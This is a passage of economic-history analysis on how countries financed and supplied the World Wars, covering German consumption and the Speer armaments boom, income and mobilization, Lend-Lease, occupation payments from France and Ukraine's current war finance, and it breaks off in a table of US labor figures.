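The output left for German civilians fell by a quarter between 1939 and 1941, according to a calculation that combines two sets of figures from Harrison's 1988 article. The war took 24 percent of Germany's net national product in 1939, after subtracting net imports, and 44 percent in 1941. The civilian share therefore fell from 76 to 56 percent. Total output grew by 2 percent over the same period, so if 1939 output is set at 100, the amount left for civilians fell from 76 to 57.

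In the same figures, military spending rose by an amount equal to about 32 percent of 1939 net product. Lower civilian use accounted for 19 of those percentage points, net imports, largely from occupied countries, for 11, and growth for only 2. In Harrison's 1998 chapter, output grows by 7 percent over those two years instead of 2, and on that series civilian use fell by about a fifth.

Civilian use includes investment and civil government, so household consumption probably fell by less. In Britain, civilian use on this measure fell by 24 percent between 1938 and 1941, and consumption by 14 percent. If German households bore the same share of the cut as British ones, their consumption fell by about 15 percent between 1939 and 1941 and by a little over 20 percent by 1943. Harrison thinks German makers of capital goods protected investment better than their British counterparts did, so German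 consumption may have fallen further than this. The accounts may also count companies' spending on new arms plants as civilian investment, which would make the amount left for households look too large.

Changing borders can distort comparisons over time. Germany annexed Austria and the Sudetenland in 1938 and parts of Poland in 1939. On Harrison's prewar figures, adding Austria alone raises German GDP by 7 percent and population by 10 percent, even with no change in what people produce or consume. Output per head falls by about 3 percent because Austrians were poorer. If later figures cover a larger territory than earlier ones, total consumption will look too high and consumption per head may look too low.

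The growth of the army causes a different error. As Harrison pointed out in reply to Overy, soldiers' food and clothing moved to the military budget. Between 1939 and 1941 the armed forces grew by 2.8 million, about 4 percent of the prewar population of Germany and Austria. The average increase was probably somewhat larger, because the 1939 figure seems to describe the army after it had called up its reserves. If these men had previously consumed as much as the average person, moving their consumption to the military budget would account for 4 or more percentage points of the estimated 15 percent fall.

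German consumption fell substantially before Speer took office, even with a generous allowance for what soldiers consumed. Adjusting for declining quality and restricted choice would make the fall larger, as it would in the American and British figures.

### Where the slack was

If Germany was already spending so much, its low arms output in 1941 needs another explanation. Real military spending rose by about 30 percent between 1940 and 1941 on Harrison's 1988 figures, while Goldsmith's measure of munitions stayed flat. Between 1942 and 1943, spending rose by only about 22 percent, but munitions rose by 59 percent.

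Part of Germany's early war spending went to soldiers. The armed forces grew by 27 percent between 1940 and 1941. The ratio of munitions spending to military pay fell from 1.0 in 1940 to 0.8 in 1941, when Britain's ratio was 3.4. Harrison argues that Germany was building an army too large for its industry to equip.

Harrison, following Overy, places the remaining slack in "wasteful intermediate uses within military industry", not in household consumption. German arms makers relied on small firms and skilled craftsmen who kept improving their products. This produced good weapons, but at high cost and in small numbers, and often left machines underused. On this account, Speer could raise output without taking much more from civilians because the arms industry could make better use of the workers and materials it already had.

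This also helps explain why so few workers seemed to move into war industries. The employment figures group workers by industry, so an engineering worker who switched from making typewriters to making machine guns stayed in the same group. Agriculture further limited the available labor. Tooze, in *Chartbook newsletter 25*, stresses Germany's large and inefficient peasant farming sector, and notes that more people worked on farms in the 1940s than served in the armed forces. Many people whom the older view might count as unmobilized were growing food.

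Both interpretations can therefore be partly right. Germany had unused potential in 1941, but the older interpretation is wrong about where it lay.

### What caused the armaments miracle

Some of the miracle came from the choice of statistics. Speer's staff deliberately used January and February 1942, when output was low, as the base of their index. Starting there also hid the large increase between 1938 and 1940. Output doubled between 1942 and 1944 in Goldsmith's annual figures but more than tripled in the index, which compares a weak winter with the best month of the war.

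Budraß and colleagues found other problems with the index. It included repaired equipment, even though repairs took much less work than building new weapons. It also included goods made in occupied countries such as Poland, where arms production for Germany almost quadrupled between February 1942 and May 1944. Wagenführ's productivity estimate is too high, as he acknowledged, because it divides this wider output by the number of workers inside Germany alone.

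Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, went further and revised the output and productivity series for the whole arms industry. They found no break in 1942, only a continuous expansion in which 1941 was the exceptional year. They describe the miracle as "only a statistical construct". Their criticism of the sudden change attributed to Speer is persuasive, but the number of tanks built each year still almost tripled between 1942 and 1944. Aircraft numbers also almost tripled, although this overstates the growth because production was shifting from bombers to smaller fighters.

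Aircraft made up about 40 percent of German arms production, and Speer did not directly control their manufacture until March 1944. Field Marshal Erhard Milch ran the program for the aviation ministry, within broad limits that Speer set. The industry had also adopted several of Speer's reforms before he took office. It had used fixed-price contracts since 1937, and in 1938 the government told manufacturers to concentrate on a few types of aircraft.

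The clearest example is the Ju 88, a twin-engine bomber. Göring established the program in 1938, with the manufacturer Junkers in charge. Other firms made particular parts, such as wings and tail units, and Junkers shared its designs and methods with them. Planners expected workers to become faster with practice, and predicted that Junkers would need 25,000 hours of work for the thousandth aircraft, compared with at least 30,000 for the bomber that preceded the Ju 88. Average hours at three of the firms fell from 100,000 per aircraft in October 1939 to 15,317 in August 1941, six months before Speer became minister.

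Budraß and colleagues also studied annual audits of seven aircraft companies that made up about half of the industry. Value added per manual worker grew by 17.3 percent in both 1938 and 1939, by 9.2 percent in 1940 and by 6 percent in 1941. Under Speer it grew by 3.5 percent in 1942 and 3.7 percent in 1943. These rates compound to about 59 percent over the first four years and 7 percent over the next two. But the audits recorded value at current prices, and aircraft prices were falling, so the real gains may have been larger, including under Speer.

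They attribute most of the early gains to learning. Ilzetzki's objection about American aircraft plants applies here too, because better machines and organization could have lowered the working hours per aircraft as output accumulated. But changing products clearly set firms back. Average working hours per Ju 88 rose for a few months in spring 1941, when firms introduced a new version. The Heinkel plant at Oranienburg had the highest productivity of the seven companies in 1940. It then switched from complete bombers to Ju 88 wings, and in 1942 to a different bomber. Its productivity fell after each change, though the second coincided with the arrival of many untrained concentration camp prisoners.

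Growth in plant and labor explains another part of the miracle. Before 1941 the seven companies' fixed assets grew by an average of 18.3 percent a year and their manual workforce by 24.5 percent. Both kept growing after that, and the companies relied increasingly on foreign and forced workers. *Machine Tools and Mass Production* (2016), a comparison of the German and American arms booms, attributes more of the growth in Germany than in the United States to capital investment. It also finds that higher productivity mattered in both countries.

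Speer tried to bring the allocation of inputs under central control, but Harrison reports that he never fully succeeded and could not extend his authority over German labor. Any effect of better allocation is hard to separate from the effect of the new plants and workers that became available at the same time.

Budraß and colleagues warn that aircraft may not be typical, since other arms makers seem to have kept cost-plus contracts until 1942. In his 1998 chapter, Harrison dates the move to mass production to 1942–43 and credits it with large gains. Speer's reforms may therefore have mattered more for tanks and guns than for aircraft, where earlier investment and accumulated experience had made much of the increase in output possible.

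### The delay between spending and weapons

The military share can rise years before weapons output does. Suppose a government raises war spending from 20 to 60 units a year and keeps it there. The army takes 30. For the first two years, half of the other 30 goes into building factories, which leaves 15 for weapons. In the third year the factories are ready and all 30 go into weapons. Weapons output has doubled even though war spending has not changed. If workers have also learned to make each weapon with half the resources, it has quadrupled.

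Earlier historians of Germany mistakenly treated the rise in weapons output after 1942 as the start of mobilization. Weapons output can lag behind spending, so a country that mobilizes fully in the first year may not produce many weapons until the third. For the same reason, judging by spending alone might lead someone to overestimate how many weapons the army had early on.

The gain from experience on the Ju 88 was much larger than in the example. A workforce supplying 10 million hours a month could build 100 bombers a month at 100,000 hours per aircraft, and about 650 at 15,317 hours. The reduction in hours took almost two years, and moving more workers into the factories in 1939 would not by itself have made them experienced.

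The length of the delay also depended on whether labor and the other inputs to production were available. German aircraft companies had more plant than they could staff in the late 1930s, and labor shortages later prevented many firms from running two or three shifts. Like the United States, Germany had built many of its arms factories, but it began several years earlier and took longer to use them fully. This qualifies Gropman's contrast between the United States, which built factories first, and Germany, which got more from existing ones.

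Delay put Germany at a disadvantage because its enemies were also expanding munitions production. In 1940 Germany made more munitions than any other country. By 1944 its output had risen to $17 billion, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together made $69 billion worth that year.

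## Why richer economies could commit more

The Allies outproduced Germany partly because their combined economies were larger, but total output alone is a poor guide to how much a country could commit to a war. Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, argues that national income per head mattered most. Broadberry and Harrison (2005), in *The Economics of World War I*, make the same argument about the First World War.

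The British Empire shows why an economy's size could be a misleading guide to how much it could commit to war. In 1913, Britain had 46 million people with an average income of nearly $5,000 a year at 1990 prices. Its colonies, excluding self-governing dominions such as Canada, had 380 million people with an average of less than $700. The two produced about the same total output. But most of the colonies' output kept their own people alive, colonial governments could not easily tax the rest, and much of it was thousands of miles from the fighting.

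Higher income gave a country a larger margin above subsistence for the state to draw on. It also usually came with the railways, banks, wholesale traders and competent officials that a government needed to find out what the country had, tax or buy it, and move it to where the war required it. Harrison thinks no country could have spent half its income on war before the 20th century. Too many people had to work the land, and governments without the telegraph, the typewriter and a literate population could not count, tax and direct the rest cheaply enough.

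### How Russia's towns ran out of food

Before 1914, many experts expected a farming country like Russia to withstand a long war better than Britain. Its peasants fed themselves, and grain that it normally exported could go to its own towns. Britain, which imported much of its food, would starve. In fact British and American farmers produced more because they received higher prices, while Russian towns went hungry. Broadberry and Harrison describe how this happened in poor countries:

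1. The army took young men and horses from the farms, so harvests shrank.
2. Factories switched to weapons and uniforms and stopped making the cloth and metal goods that peasants usually bought.
3. Peasants had little to gain from selling grain, so they ate more of it themselves, fed it to their animals or stored it.
4. The government bought food for the army first, at low fixed prices that gave peasants even less reason to sell.
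5. Food prices soared in the towns, workers went hungry, and war production fell.

A moderate fall in the harvest could therefore cause a severe shortage in the towns. Suppose villages harvest 100 units of grain, keep 75 and sell 25 to the towns. The harvest then falls to 80, and the villages keep 70. Only 10 units reach the market, and if the army takes 7 of them, the towns get 3.

*Russia in the Great War* (Markevich 2019) reports evidence on the first three steps. In 1901, a government commission estimated that about half of rural labor was surplus, which implied that the army could take millions of men without reducing the harvest. Markevich and Castañeda Dower compared districts that lost different proportions of their workers. The draft depended on men's legal and family status at age 21, which had little to do with the state of local farming, so the comparison should show the effect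 of losing the workers. For each 1 percent of farm labor a district lost, its grain area fell by about 3 percent.

Russia's grain output fell by about a fifth, which Markevich thinks was too little to explain the food crisis by itself. Private farms, which had supplied most of the grain sold in peacetime, reduced their planting more than communal farms. Communal farmers also switched from wheat and barley, which they sold, to rye, which they ate. Markevich attributes both changes partly to uncertainty, because communal land guaranteed a household a minimum income whatever happened in the market.

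Russian peasants were unwilling to sell their grain during the First World War, so better transport, which the government saw as the solution, could not have ended the food shortage. The railways were also overstretched, as 1914-1918-Online's *Organization of War Economies (Russian Empire)* (2014) notes. Bread queues in Petrograd led to the overthrow of the monarchy in February 1917, and in March the new Provisional Government declared a state monopoly on grain at fixed prices. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Food Supply*, the scheme relied on money keeping its value and on peasants having goods to buy with it. Neither condition was met. The government did not start to double its grain prices until September, and by October some regiments in the north were beginning to starve. Russian output in 1917 was about a third below its 1913 level.

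### Austria-Hungary, Germany and France

Austria-Hungary had an income of about $2,000 per head in 1913, compared with $1,500 in Russia, but it had the same trouble with its peasants. By Broadberry and Harrison's figures, its military spending never exceeded a third of national income and had fallen to a quarter by 1917–18. In Britain, total government spending rose from 8 percent of national income in 1913 to 64 percent in 1916. The British figure includes civilian spending, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

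Germany's income was almost twice Austria-Hungary's, yet hunger in its cities became as acute as in Russia's. Germany had efficient heavy industry but a large, unproductive farming sector, which it had protected from foreign competition. It also needed nitrates for fertilizer and explosives, and the war cut off its overseas supplies. German chemists developed an artificial substitute, but the arms industry used most of it.

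France fits the pattern less well. By 1918 its output had fallen to 64 percent of the 1913 level, lower than Austria's at 73 percent, although France had been much richer. Its government was still spending more than half of national income. Richer allies supplied France and lent it money, so its endurance cannot be attributed to French income alone.

### China, Italy and Japan

China's economy was the first to collapse in the Second World War. China had almost six times Japan's population, but its income of $778 per head was only a third of Japan's. According to Harrison, its economy disintegrated after Japan's full-scale attack in 1937, and it avoided complete defeat only because it was too large for Japan to occupy. Harrison's table of military shares omits China, so its case supports the argument about endurance but can't establish a precise relation between income and military spending.

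Italy's military share peaked at 23 percent of output in 1941 and did not rise again as the war turned against it. Harrison attributes this low limit to the loss of imports, especially fuel and industrial materials. Italian factories made 3,500 combat aircraft in 1941 and 2,800 in 1942, while British output rose from 13,200 to 17,700. The population's basic needs do not explain the limit. Italian income was $3,244 per head in 1938, so even if people had needed $1,000 each to live on, the state could in principle have taken more than two-thirds of income.

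Japan's military share was 22 percent in 1939, two years into its war with China. It rose slowly to 33 percent in 1942, reached 43 percent in 1943, then jumped to 76 percent in 1944. Ono's *Total War from the Economic Perspective* puts the 1944 figure at 80 percent of national income. Following the economist Jerome Cohen, Ono writes that American leaders tried to raise total production, while Japanese leaders believed they already had enough capacity and concentrated on diverting it from civilian use.

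Inflation explains at most part of the surge, since combat aircraft production rose by 57 percent in 1944 and warship production doubled. But the 76 percent share is at current prices, and Harrison has no constant-price figures to show how much of the increase was real. If that share is right, the output left for civilians fell by nearly 60 percent in one year. Klein writes in a History.com article that rice sold on the black market for about 70 times its legal price after the poor harvest of 1944. Japanese output fell by about a quarter in 1945.

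In Japan, blockade did more of the damage than peasants did. Okazaki and Okubo (2024), in *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s*, describe how American submarines cut Japan off from the raw materials of the territories it had conquered. Japan responded by building merchant ships faster and replacing imported materials with domestic ones. Okazaki and Okubo credit these measures with keeping Japan in the war for more than three and a half years.

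### How closely income and mobilization were related

The table compares 1938 income per head, at 1990 prices, with two measures of mobilization from Harrison's figures. The middle column gives the rise in the military share during each country's first full year of war, which Harrison takes to be 1940 for Britain and Germany, 1941 for Italy and 1942 for the others.

| Country | Income per head, 1938 | Rise in first full year (points) | Peak share (percent) |
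|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $6,134 | 20 | 42 |
| Britain | $5,983 | 29 | 55 |
| Germany | $5,126 | 17 | 70 |
| Italy | $3,244 | 11 | 23 |
| Japan | $2,356 | 6 | 76 |
| Soviet Union | $2,150 | 33 | 61 |

Richer countries did not generally reach higher peak shares. Across the six countries, the correlation between income and peak share was weak, at about −0.2. The United States, the richest, had a lower peak than every country except Italy, and Japan, the second poorest, had the highest.

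The speed of mobilization fits Harrison's argument better, but only if the Soviet Union is excluded. The correlation between income and the first-year rise is about 0.9 for the other five countries and 0.2 for all six. The choice of year also helps the argument, because Japan's first year is taken as 1942, the first full year of its wider war, although it had been fighting in China since 1937.

Harrison tests the relation between income and mobilization with 14 cases, eight from the First World War and six from the Second. His equation uses four factors to predict how much the share of output committed to war rose in the first year: income per head, which war it was, whether an ocean separated the country from the main fighting, and whether the country was the Soviet Union. These factors account for 82 percent of the variation. On average, a country with twice the income per head of another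 would have raised its share by about 19 percentage points more in the first year.

That result depends on how he treats the Soviet Union. He gives it a separate variable, which is meant to capture its command economy, run by state orders. Because no other country has this variable, the equation fits the Soviet figure perfectly, whatever the true cause. Without it, the equation explains only 43 percent of the variation, and the effect of income is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. On income alone, the full equation would predict a Soviet rise of about 1 point instead of 33.

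Growth in output is a weaker test of whether income mattered. Across 20 cases, income and which world war it was explain about 60 percent of the variation in how output changed during the first four years. But once Harrison also accounts for distance from the fighting, income has no clear effect, because the most distant countries were mostly rich. He also leaves out Italy in the First World War, where the accepted estimates show output rising by at least a third, which would be an extraordinary success for a fairly poor country. He thinks these estimates are probably wrong, but admits that including them would make his conclusion less clear.

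The evidence on soldiers is stronger. Across 19 cases from the First World War, Broadberry and Harrison find that income, distance and time spent at war explain 91 percent of the variation in the share of men aged 15 to 49 who served. Each additional $1,000 of income per head was associated with a share almost 8 percentage points higher. In the Second World War, income and distance explain about three-quarters of the variation in the size of armed forces across 17 countries. The Soviet Union fits this pattern because, although it could force people to consume less, it still needed a great many workers to feed and clothe the population.

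The 14 cases on spending cover only ten countries, because four appear in both wars. They do not include Russia in the First World War, the clearest example of a poor economy collapsing. The poorest countries also kept the worst accounts. This limited evidence can show that richer countries usually mobilized faster, but not whether the cause was their margin above subsistence or their better administration and transport, because rich countries had both.

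### Distance, planning and need

Italy and Japan count against historians' earlier explanation of differences in mobilization, which was based on how near a country was to the fighting and how centrally the state planned its economy. Harrison points out that Italy's military share of output stayed low even when the Allies invaded, and that Japan's remained modest until 1943. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States did rank in the same order on nearness, planning and military share, but three countries can easily fall into the same order by chance.

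Distance from the fighting still had some effect. In the First World War, government spending in Australia, Canada and the United States peaked at only about 17 percent of national income, though all three were rich. In Harrison's equation, an ocean between a country and the fighting lowers the first-year rise by about 18 points. Distance mattered less by the Second World War, since American spending rose faster in 1942 than the equation predicts.

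Detailed planning explains even less. The Soviet Union mobilized fastest while its administration was in chaos, and Germany committed a high share of its output to the war despite having rival authorities. Japan's economy became highly centralized, but the results came late and collapse soon followed. Harrison concludes that the important thing was to keep the economy connected under pressure. Stalin's government did this largely by controlling the harvest.

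The best explanation for the low American peak is that the United States didn't need to commit a larger share. In 1943, 42 percent of American output was worth about twice as much as 70 percent of German output. Harrison notes that the United States and Britain together had far more output than their enemies, so the exact share mattered much less to them than to the Soviet Union, which was fighting an economy larger than its own. The American share therefore reflects how much the government chose to spend rather than the most it could have taken. Peak shares are also a poor test of the argument about income, because a rich country could win without approaching its limit.

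Broadberry and Harrison answer Overy's objection about morale and organization by arguing that both sides repaired such weaknesses after defeats when they had the resources and the time. Germany's offensives of 1914 and 1918 shocked the Allies into reorganizing, and the Allies could then use their larger supplies. But a country could lose before it had time to recover, as France did in 1940, although it was richer than Italy or Japan.

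The effect of sea control is harder to separate from that of income. Britain, like Italy and Japan, depended on imports, but it had a stronger navy and, from 1941, American aid. Its higher income also helped, because efficient farms, transport and rationing made better use of what arrived. Germany also faced a blockade and still raised its military share to 70 percent, but it had conquered much of industrial Europe and could draw on its output.

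## Resources from abroad: aid, debt and occupation

Germany took most of its foreign resources by conquest. Britain and the Soviet Union relied on American aid, and Britain also borrowed and sold assets. The table gives Harrison's 1988 estimates of net imports as a percentage of net national product.

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −1 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −6 | – |
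| Britain | 8 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Soviet Union | – | – | – | 9 | 18 | 17 | – |
| Germany | 1 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 16 | – | – |

Net imports peaked at 17 or 18 percent of national income in Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany. In those peak years, they equaled 35 percent of military spending in Britain and about a quarter in the other two countries.

Military spending can keep rising after a country stops taking more from its own economy. In Harrison's later figures for the Soviet Union, at 1937 prices, military spending rose from 101.4 billion rubles in 1942 to 117.2 billion in 1944. Net imports rose by almost as much, from 7.8 to 22.9 billion. The domestic contribution, which is military spending minus net imports, was therefore almost constant at 93.6 billion rubles in 1942, 94.2 billion in 1943 and 94.3 billion in 1944. Because output was recovering, that contribution fell from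 56 to 43 percent of GNP, and almost all of the extra output went to civilian use.

### Lend-Lease

The United States supplied about $50 billion of goods and services under Lend-Lease. Britain and the Commonwealth received about $31 billion and the Soviet Union about $11 billion, with much of the rest going to France and China. The recipients provided about $8 billion of goods and services in return. Harrison estimates that Lend-Lease accounted for about 15 percent of American military spending and never more than 6 percent of national income.

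The table is only an approximate guide to aid as a share of output, because it covers all trade. It works best for the Soviet Union, whose wartime net imports were mostly Allied aid. Harrison's later figures, which use gross product and higher estimates of Soviet output, put these imports at about 5 percent of output in 1942 and 10 percent in 1943 and 1944. The table is less useful for Britain. In the table, British net imports peak in 1940, before Lend-Lease began, although Harrison's text puts the peak in 1941. By 1944 they had fallen to 9 percent of output, but almost 40 percent of Britain's armaments came from overseas.

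The Allies pooled military effort as well as goods. Britain and the Soviet Union provided the bases for attacking Germany and did much of the fighting. From June 1941 to January 1944, Soviet forces always faced at least 90 percent of Germany's frontline ground troops. In 1943 the United States had 16 percent of its workforce in uniform, compared with 22 percent in Britain and 23 percent in the Soviet Union. Germany, Italy and Japan pooled much less, and Harrison describes each as depending on its own isolated empire.

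### How much aid mattered to the Soviet Union

Measuring aid as a share of output understates the value of goods that Soviet industry could not easily make in time. The Soviet Union met its own needs for guns and shells, and imports peaked at a fifth of its tanks in 1942 and a quarter of its aircraft in late 1943. But the United States sent more than 400,000 trucks and jeeps, over 4 million tons of food and large numbers of machine tools. Allied deliveries of aluminum roughly matched Soviet production. Harrison thinks the trucks, tractors and canned food gave the Red Army "decisive mobility" as it drove the Germans west.

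A small quantity of a scarce material can greatly increase output. An aircraft industry might have enough workers, engines and machines to build 100 planes a month, but enough aluminum for only 60. If aluminum makes up 2 percent of a plane's cost, importing enough to build the other 40 would cost less than one plane. Valuing a ton of American canned meat at prewar prices similarly understates its importance, because those prices don't reflect the country's wartime food shortage.

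The example exaggerates the effect if planners could have found substitutes. Without American trucks, some tank plants could have made trucks instead. The army would have had fewer tanks, but it would not have lost all the mobility that the imports provided.

Soviet officials played down the aid after the war. Nikolai Voznesensky, the wartime planning chief, put it at about 4 percent of Soviet industrial production. Stalin privately gave it much more credit, according to Khrushchev.

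The timing of deliveries partly supports the official Soviet view. On Harrison's later figures, only about a sixth of the net imports of 1941 to 1944 had arrived by the end of 1942. By then the Red Army had already stopped the Germans outside Moscow and surrounded an army at Stalingrad. Harrison's 1988 article describes the Soviet Union at that point as fully mobilized for a war it could no longer lose. But larger deliveries in 1943 helped relieve strain on the civilian economy. Aid therefore probably did more to speed the Soviet advance than to prevent defeat in 1941. Its importance in 1942 is harder to judge, because the economy was so close to its limit that even small deliveries could have mattered.

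### British asset sales and sterling debts

Before Lend-Lease, Britain had to pay for American supplies in gold or dollars. The government took over foreign shares and bonds from British owners, paid them in pounds and sold the securities abroad. By the end of the war, Britain had sold about £1.1 billion of overseas investments. Income from the investments it still held paid for some imports, so the current-account deficit was somewhat smaller than the net imports in the table.

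Britain paid for much of what it used in India, Egypt and other countries by running up debts in its own currency. When British forces needed grain, cloth or rail transport in India, the colonial government paid local suppliers in rupees, and London credited India with pounds. India could not freely spend this money during the war, because Britain had few goods to export and restricted the exchange of pounds for dollars. By 1945 Britain owed other countries more than £3 billion, including over £1 billion to India.

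Indians had to give up the goods immediately, whatever Britain later repaid. Issuing rupees to pay for them also raised prices, which hurt people who had to buy their food. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed 2 to 3 million people. Its causes included wartime inflation, the loss of rice imports from Burma and the government's failure to provide relief, but historians disagree about how much each contributed.

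### How Germany made France pay

Germany seized equipment and materials when it conquered France in 1940, but it soon bought most of what it wanted with French money. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) describes how the French government at Vichy kept control of economic policy and had to raise the money, so Germany's collection costs were low.

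The largest payments were occupation charges. Germany charged France 20 million marks a day, or 400 million francs at the official exchange rate, for the troops occupying it. This was far more than the troops cost, and at first Germany received more francs than it could spend.

The official rate of 20 francs to the mark overvalued the mark by at least 50 percent. Goods priced at 200 francs cost a German buyer 10 marks, instead of the 15 they would have cost at a rate of about 13.3 francs. Because the occupation charge was a fixed number of marks, the official rate also meant that France owed 400 million francs a day instead of about 267 million.

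Germany obtained further goods on credit through a clearing agreement, under which the two countries settled their trade through official accounts:

1. A French firm sold goods to a German buyer, who paid marks into the clearing account.
2. The Bank of France paid the firm in francs and received a claim on those marks.
3. French importers could use the marks to buy German goods, but Germany sold France much less than it bought.
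4. The unspent marks accumulated as a debt that Germany owed France.

By the end of 1943 this debt had reached 118.8 billion francs. Pierre Cathala, the French finance minister, still insisted that Germany would repay it.

| | Payments to Germany (billions of francs) | Share of French GDP (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5 |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8 |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9 |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5 |
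| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9 |

These percentages are uncertain. The GDP figures leave out much of the black market, which makes the payments look too large relative to output, but the payments exclude what Germany seized without compensation. The occupation also lasted for only part of 1940 and 1944.

After adjustment for inflation, France's occupation payments to Germany came to 111 percent of its 1939 GDP. The reparations France paid after its defeat by Prussia in 1871 came to 25 percent of a year's GDP, and it borrowed some of that money abroad. Vichy could not borrow abroad, so the French had to give up the resources during the war. The government raised 30 percent of the money through taxes, 36 percent by borrowing at home and 34 percent by creating money.

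Occhino and colleagues use a model of economic growth to estimate that the payments cost French households the equivalent of a 16 percent cut in consumption for 20 years. This figure spreads the cost over time, so it does not measure the fall in consumption in any wartime year. It also excludes the burden of wage and price controls and of the workers Germany drafted. The published version of the study, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), describes its estimates as lower bounds.

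French negotiators protested when they learned the size of the occupation charge. But according to *Currying Maximum Favor*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the 2008 article, the Vichy government later gave Germany far more money and labor than the armistice required. In 1941 its leaders expected Britain to surrender and hoped to improve France's position in a Europe under German control.

### Why the west yielded more than the east

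France was Germany's largest source of occupation revenue. According to British government figures reported by Time, the annual charges on France, Belgium, Norway, the Netherlands and Denmark totaled $4.9 billion, of which France owed nearly four-fifths. The historian Alan Milward estimated that over the whole war, Germany's revenue from all occupied countries equaled 40 percent of what it raised through its own taxes. France supplied 42 percent of that foreign revenue.

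Harrison reports an estimate by the political scientist Peter Liberman that Germany extracted 30 to 40 percent of the wartime national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway. It took a similar share from Bohemia-Moravia, the industrial western part of Czechoslovakia. It obtained much less from the farming regions of eastern Europe, and in some places almost nothing. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union partly to secure food and raw materials, but France alone provided as much food as all the occupied Soviet territory, and more industrial materials.

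The difference fits the argument that richer economies have a larger margin above subsistence. Western Europe also had working factories, railways and governments through which Germany could collect taxes and place orders. Liberman emphasizes the help of local collaborators. But the east suffered far more fighting and destruction and a much more violent German occupation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of income.

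Occupation reduced output even in western Europe, so Germany was taking its share from a smaller total. By Harrison's figures, French GDP was 45 percent lower in 1943 than in 1939. Liberman attributes the decline in western Europe to shortages of raw materials rather than to resistance.

The historian Götz Aly has argued that plunder paid for 70 percent of Germany's war, counting property taken from German and Austrian Jews as well as resources from occupied countries. Tooze's *chartbook 186 solicitous dictatorship* describes the sensation this claim caused. The figure is hard to reconcile with national accounts, which put net imports at no more than a quarter of German military spending. Net imports leave out property stolen within Germany and the unpaid or underpaid labor of foreign workers and prisoners there, but these would have to be very large to make up the difference.

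Monetary measures also leave out most of the suffering and death. German planners intended to feed their army from Soviet farmland and expected millions of people there to starve. About 3 million captured Soviet soldiers died in German hands, many of them from hunger. In Greece, famine under the occupation killed perhaps 300,000 people. Germany and its collaborators murdered about 6 million Jews and took their homes, businesses and belongings. Much of this killing and destruction reduced the labor and output that Germany could exploit.

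### Ukraine's war finance

Ukraine is currently financing a large war effort with help from abroad. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that Ukrainian military spending reached $84.1 billion in 2025, equal to 40 percent of GDP and 63 percent of government spending. The GDP share was close to the American peak of 42 percent of GNP in 1943 and 1944. In 2024, military spending was 34 percent of GDP, and Ukraine devoted all its tax revenue to it, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine recorded the world's highest military burden in 2024, think tank reports*.

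Foreign partners gave or lent Ukraine $52.2 billion for its state budget in 2025. The largest part, $37.9 billion, came as loans from the G7 group of wealthy countries, which plan to recover the money from interest on frozen Russian assets. Ukraine does not have to repay these loans itself.

The budget support equaled about 25 percent of Ukraine's GDP. Subtracting all of it from military spending, which was 40 percent of GDP, would leave about 15 percent, but this probably understates the domestic effort. Some of the money supported civilian services, and foreign finance can exceed net imports because a government can hold some of it in reserve. The 40 percent figure also excludes donated weapons, so the total resources going into Ukraine's war effort were larger. SIPRI expects Ukrainian spending to keep growing in 2026 if the war continues, with help from a large European Union loan.

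### Transfers in the world as a whole

A country can use more than it produces only if other countries use less than they produce. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units and devote 40 to war. If the first sends 10 of its 40 units to the second, the second has 50 units for its war effort. Official figures may then show military shares of 40 and 50 percent, because both countries count the 10 units. Those shares add up to 90 units, but the actual total is 80, or 40 percent of combined output.

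Transfers can change how much the world produces, for example by giving idle American factories work or by depriving French ones of materials. But net imports are zero for the world as a whole, so all the resources for war have to come out of some country's economy.

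## More labor and less upkeep of civilian capital

Two of the domestic sources of war output were temporary. People took jobs and worked extra hours that many of them gave up after the war, and owners stopped replacing buildings, vehicles and machines as they wore out.

### Where American growth came from

US GDP rose by nearly 80 percent between 1939 and 1944. *Public Spending as an Engine of Growth and Equality* (Mason and Bossie 2020) reproduces Rockoff's very rough breakdown of this growth, in percentage points of 1939 GDP.

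| Source of growth | Points |
|---|---|
| More people in work | 20 |
| Longer hours | 20 |
| Moves from less to more productive sectors | 10 |
| More capital | 10 |
| Higher productivity | 20 |

The third row covers people such as a farmhand who left for a shipyard. If he produced $500 worth of goods a year on the farm and $2,000 worth in the yard, output rose by $1,500 a year even though he worked no more hours than before.

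The first row combines unemployed people with people who had not been looking for work. Long (1952) separates them in *The Labor Force in War and Transition*. He counts soldiers as workers and converts longer hours into extra full-time workers. On this measure, the number of Americans at work rose from 45 million in April 1940 to 70 million in April 1945. Nearly 8 million of the increase came from the unemployed and over 5 million from longer hours. The other 11.5 million came from growth in the labor force, meaning everyone who was working, serving or looking for a job. Population growth accounts for 3 million of these. Most of the rest would otherwise have been at school, at home or retired. Slightly more than half of all the new entrants were women.

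Long counts a 56 percent increase in labor, more than the 40 points in Rockoff's first two rows. Soldiers probably explain much of the gap. Civilian employment rose by 22 percent between April 1939 and April 1944, which is close to Rockoff's 20 points. If his breakdown does leave out soldiers, it understates the contribution of labor and overstates that of productivity.

The productivity row is doubtful for another reason. It implies that output from a given combination of labor and capital grew by nearly 3.5 percent a year, whereas Field found that productivity fell in wartime manufacturing. Rockoff has since called Field's book persuasive. *A Revealing Window on the U.S. Economy in Depression and War* argues that the official output figures are doubtful because private working hours rose far too little between 1940 and 1944 to match the growth they show, and because less productive workers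 were replacing drafted men. Part of the mismatch is expected, since private hours exclude soldiers and GDP includes their pay.

### When the slack ran out

The table gives figures, in millions of people, from another chapter of Long's book, *The Labor Force in Mobilization*. They can be used to test Rockoff's view that idle resources mattered in 1940 and 1941 but much less once the United States was at war.

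| | April 1940 to April 1942 | April 1942 to April 1943 | April 1943 to April 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added workers and soldiers | 9.3 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
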